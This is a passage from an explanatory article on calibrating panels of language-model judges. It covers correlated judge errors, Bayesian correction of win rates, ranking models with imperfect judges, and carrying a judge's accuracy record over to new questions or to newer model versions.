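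The second explanation is more likely. If the data always list the better answer first, the constant c lets the curve predict "first" every time. This would also explain why a calibration method with no constant term left the loss on JudgeBench at 0.545, while more flexible methods reached 0.001 on all four data sets, the lowest loss possible given the limits Li set on the probabilities. Li attributes the low loss to memorizing the calibration labels, but memorizing them wouldn't help on the separate test pairs. Li also checked that the method fails on random labels, but that check can't detect the problem, because random labels aren't all the same.

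If this explanation is right, a forecast that ignored the judges would match or beat both panels, and the second table doesn't show which panel is better. Shuffling the order of the answers in every pair and repeating the calibration would show whether the explanation is right. Until then, the uncalibrated results are more reliable, and a small panel does better in them.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

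Li's general idea could still be right, because the best panel for picking answers isn't necessarily the best for estimating probabilities. In the earlier example, A is right 80% of the time, and B and C are right 70% of the time but always agree with each other. If the developer shrinks the panel's log-odds by the factor that best fits the labels, the panel's log loss is 0.47, compared with 0.50 for A alone. The panel is less accurate than A, but its probabilities reflect whether B and C agree with A.

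Li also proves that more judges can never worsen the best possible forecast for a forecaster who knows exactly what every combination of votes means, since that forecaster can ignore the extra votes. But Li's method first adds all the votes into one number, which no longer shows whether the support came from A or from B and C.

The uncalibrated results show roughly how much the judges' errors overlap. On JudgeBench, the full panel was at least 90% confident about 87% of the pairs, but right on only 77.7% of those. Many of the judges are closely related. Li sorts the 38 into nine families, and notes that LLMBar's 44 original evaluators are a few base models with different prompts. The 174 judges for RewardBench 2 come from a few similar training recipes.

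The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* has an effective size of about 2.2, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.39 between judges' errors. Adding more judges of the same kind could raise the effective size to at most 2.6.

A developer can use the labels it already has to measure how much the judges' mistakes overlap. Thirty-eight judges form 703 pairs, and if all of them have answered the same 175 labeled questions, the developer can count the joint mistakes for each pair. The estimated correlation between two judges' mistakes would have a standard error of very roughly 0.08. That is precise enough to identify judges that are near-copies of each other, but not to set a separate correction for each pair.

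### From error rates to a win rate

Often the developer doesn't need the right answer for each pair, only the share of pairs on which one model beats another. Averaging over thousands of verdicts doesn't remove the judge's errors from this win rate. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, write the measured win rate of model A over model B as

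k = p · q_A + (1 − p) · (1 − q_B).

Here p is the true win rate, q_A is the probability that the judge picks A when A's answer is better, and q_B is the probability that it picks B when B's answer is better. Suppose q_A is 0.9 and q_B is 0.7, perhaps because the judge is biased toward A's style.

| A's true win rate | A's measured win rate |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 45% |
| 45% | 57% |
| 75% | 75% |
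| 90% | 84% |

In the second row, B is the better model, but the judge reports a clear win for A. Solving the equation for p corrects this:

p = (k + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1).

With a measured rate of 0.57, this gives 0.27/0.6, or 45%. But the developer doesn't know the judge's error rates exactly. Suppose the judge compared 1,000 pairs and picked A 570 times. Its track record comes from 100 labeled pairs in an earlier comparison, where it was right on 45 of the 50 pairs in which the first model was better and on 35 of the other 50. Gao and colleagues carry the uncertainty through by drawing from Beta distributions:

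1. Draw q_A from Beta(46, 6) and q_B from Beta(36, 16).
2. Draw k from Beta(571, 431).
3. Calculate p from the formula.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty about the true win rate.

This method is called Bayesian win-rate sampling. In the example, A's estimated win rate averages about 45%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so A still has about a 26% chance of being the better model. Based on the raw count, A's win rate would have appeared to be between 54% and 60%, apparently ruling out a tie.

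Even an unlimited number of verdicts from the same judge would reduce the standard deviation only from 7.4 points to 6.9, because most of the uncertainty is about the judge. Ten times as many human labels would reduce it to about 3.4 points.

A poor judge makes the correction unstable. If the judge is right 55% of the time on both kinds of pair, the divisor is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes ten points in the corrected one. Gao and colleagues pool the same number of draws from each judge, so a poor judge widens the final distribution as much as a good one narrows it. However, this pooling helps avoid overconfidence when judges make correlated errors, since ten copies of one judge would give the same distribution as one.

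The labels might also be more useful without the judge. If people labeled 100 randomly chosen pairs from the comparison between A and B, those labels alone would estimate the win rate with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is smaller than the corrected estimate's. The correction is therefore useful mainly when a track record from one comparison is still valid in others.

Gao and colleagues found that their method brought win rates closer to human judgments on six data sets. For three of them, they had to create the two competing models by randomly assigning 80% of the preferred answers to one and 20% to the other. Because the assignment was random, the judge couldn't favor one model's style, so those tests don't show how well the correction works when a judge does favor one.

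### What a weak judge can rank

Sometimes the developer has no human labels and only wants to rank the models. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that this is possible with two score levels under fairly mild conditions, but in general impossible with three or more.

Suppose a judge either accepts or rejects each answer, and accepts 60% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time then gets 57% of its answers accepted, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 55.5% accepted. We can't calculate the true rates from these figures alone, but they rank the models correctly. The ranking stays correct for any judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, provided its error rates are the same for every model.

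The theorem assumes unlimited data. The judge shrinks a 10-point gap between the two models to 1.5 points. If errors on the two models' answers are independent, the developer would need about 8,700 questions for the smaller gap to reach twice its standard error. With human labels, about 150 questions would be enough.

To rank models correctly, it matters more that a judge's error rates are the same for every model than that they are low. If the judge accepted 55% of the second model's wrong answers because they are longer, that model would have 58.5% of its answers accepted and move into first place. Vossler and colleagues allow the error rates to differ in one case, when a judge scores its own answers. With at least two judges and four models, the developer can then leave out each judge's scores for itself and still recover the ranking.

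When a judge grades answers on three levels, the same scores can support opposite rankings of two models. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from model X and 100 from model Y as bad (1 point), fair (2) or good (3).

| | Bad | Fair | Good | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, as the judge graded it | 22 | 60 | 18 | 1.96 |
| Y, as the judge graded it | 40 | 20 | 40 | 2.00 |
| X, if the judge calls a fifth of fair answers bad | 7 | 75 | 18 | 2.11 |
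| Y, if the judge calls a fifth of fair answers bad | 35 | 25 | 40 | 2.05 |

Y is better if the judge makes no mistakes, but X is better if the judge grades one in five fair answers as bad. Both possibilities fit the judge's grades exactly, and asking more questions would not show which is true. With only two grade levels, correcting for the judge's mistakes stretches or shifts all the models' scores in the same way, but with three, it can raise the score of a model with many fair answers more than that of a model with few.

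Vossler and colleagues therefore use priors to supply the missing knowledge about the judge's errors, then vary the priors to see whether the ranking changes. In some of their tests, this raised the share of uncertainty intervals that contained the true rank by 30%. A developer can also ask for a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether an answer is good enough to use. This ranks the models by their share of usable answers, and that ranking may differ from one based on average quality.

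### Moving a record to other questions

A judge's record depends on the questions used to test it. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of coding questions and 60% of essays. If 80% of the labeled questions are about code and the rest are essays, its record will approach 84%. On a new set with 80% essays and 20% code, it will be right only 66% of the time. More labeled questions with the old mix would make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate of 84%.

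Difficulty can matter as much as subject. In Li's tests, calibration on hard pairs worked well for easy ones, but calibration on easy pairs worked much less well for hard ones. The suspected labeling problem may affect these figures too. The order of the answers also matters. In the JudgeBench data, one language-model judge gave consistent verdicts only 40% of the time when the same two answers were swapped, while the most consistent judge did so 85% of the time.

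A system can learn from the details of each case when to rely on a source, instead of keeping a separate record for each type of question. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) does this for people who make decisions with an AI adviser. It uses a contextual bandit, which is a bandit algorithm that receives a description of each case before it chooses. The algorithm gets the facts of the case and everyone's opinions, estimates which answer will earn the highest reward, and recommends trusting whoever gave that answer. It keeps no general estimate of anyone's accuracy.

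On data from three earlier studies, following the algorithm would have earned 10 to 38% more than the original participants did. It is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing whom to trust, because the algorithm also gets the facts of the case and may have learned to solve some cases itself. Henrique and Santos did not test whether people would follow its recommendations in live use.

### Replacing a judge with a newer model

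A test of judgment about research gives little support for assuming that a newer version of a judge is at least as accurate as the one it replaces. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences, and the judge has to pick the proposal they preferred in each pair. Other researchers would match these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite doing very well on general tests.

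The test is too small to show which models are better judges. If a model guesses on 92 pairs, its score has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the best of ten independent guessers would score about 58% on average. The scores in Baig and colleagues' paper range from about 41% to 60%, which is roughly what guessing would produce. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. The result may also depend on the test conditions. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

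So the developer should keep the old judge's mean as a starting point, without raising it for the newer model, and widen the distribution. How far to widen it depends on how much accuracy usually changes between versions. Suppose the old judge was right on 160 of 200 labeled questions, so its record is Beta(161, 41), with mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.03. If replacements typically change accuracy by 10 points in either direction, the variances add:

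0.03² + 0.10² ≈ 0.104².

The Beta distribution with mean 0.80 and this standard deviation is about Beta(11, 3), as if the new judge had already given ten right answers and two wrong ones.

| Typical change between versions | What 200 old answers are worth for the new judge |
| --- | --- |
| none | 200 answers |
| 5 points | about 46 answers |
| 10 points | about 12 answers |
| 20 points | about 1 answer |

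This forgets much of the old record at once, when the judge is replaced, instead of a little after every answer. If the new judge is right on 30 of its first 50 labeled questions, its estimated accuracy falls to 0.64. It would still be 0.76 if the old record had kept its full weight.

Unlike a lender with a new advisor, the developer can usually test the new judge on all the old labeled questions right away, without new human labels. It then needs the widened prior only until those results are in, or for types of question it has never labeled. But old questions may overstate the new judge's accuracy if they were in its training data. Running several versions on the same questions also shows how much accuracy typically changes from one version to the next, if the set is large enough. With 92 questions, sampling noise alone makes two equally good judges differ by about 7 points.

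### Calibrating once or while judging

Gao and colleagues, Li, and Vossler and colleagues analyze a finished set of verdicts. Their methods don't choose which judge to ask next or update track records between verdicts. Henrique and Santos use a method that does learn after each decision, but they run it on stored data and without Thompson sampling.

A developer who grades answers continuously could easily keep the judges' records up to date by sending a random 5% of pairs to a person and asking every judge about those pairs. With 1,000 pairs and forty judges, the 50 human labels would be enough to check 2,000 verdicts. Every judge would get the same questions, so a good judge with an unlucky start would still be tested again, and the developer wouldn't need Thompson sampling's random draws to explore. Thompson sampling becomes useful when asking every judge is impractical even on the 50 labeled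 pairs, for example because each verdict requires running a long experiment.
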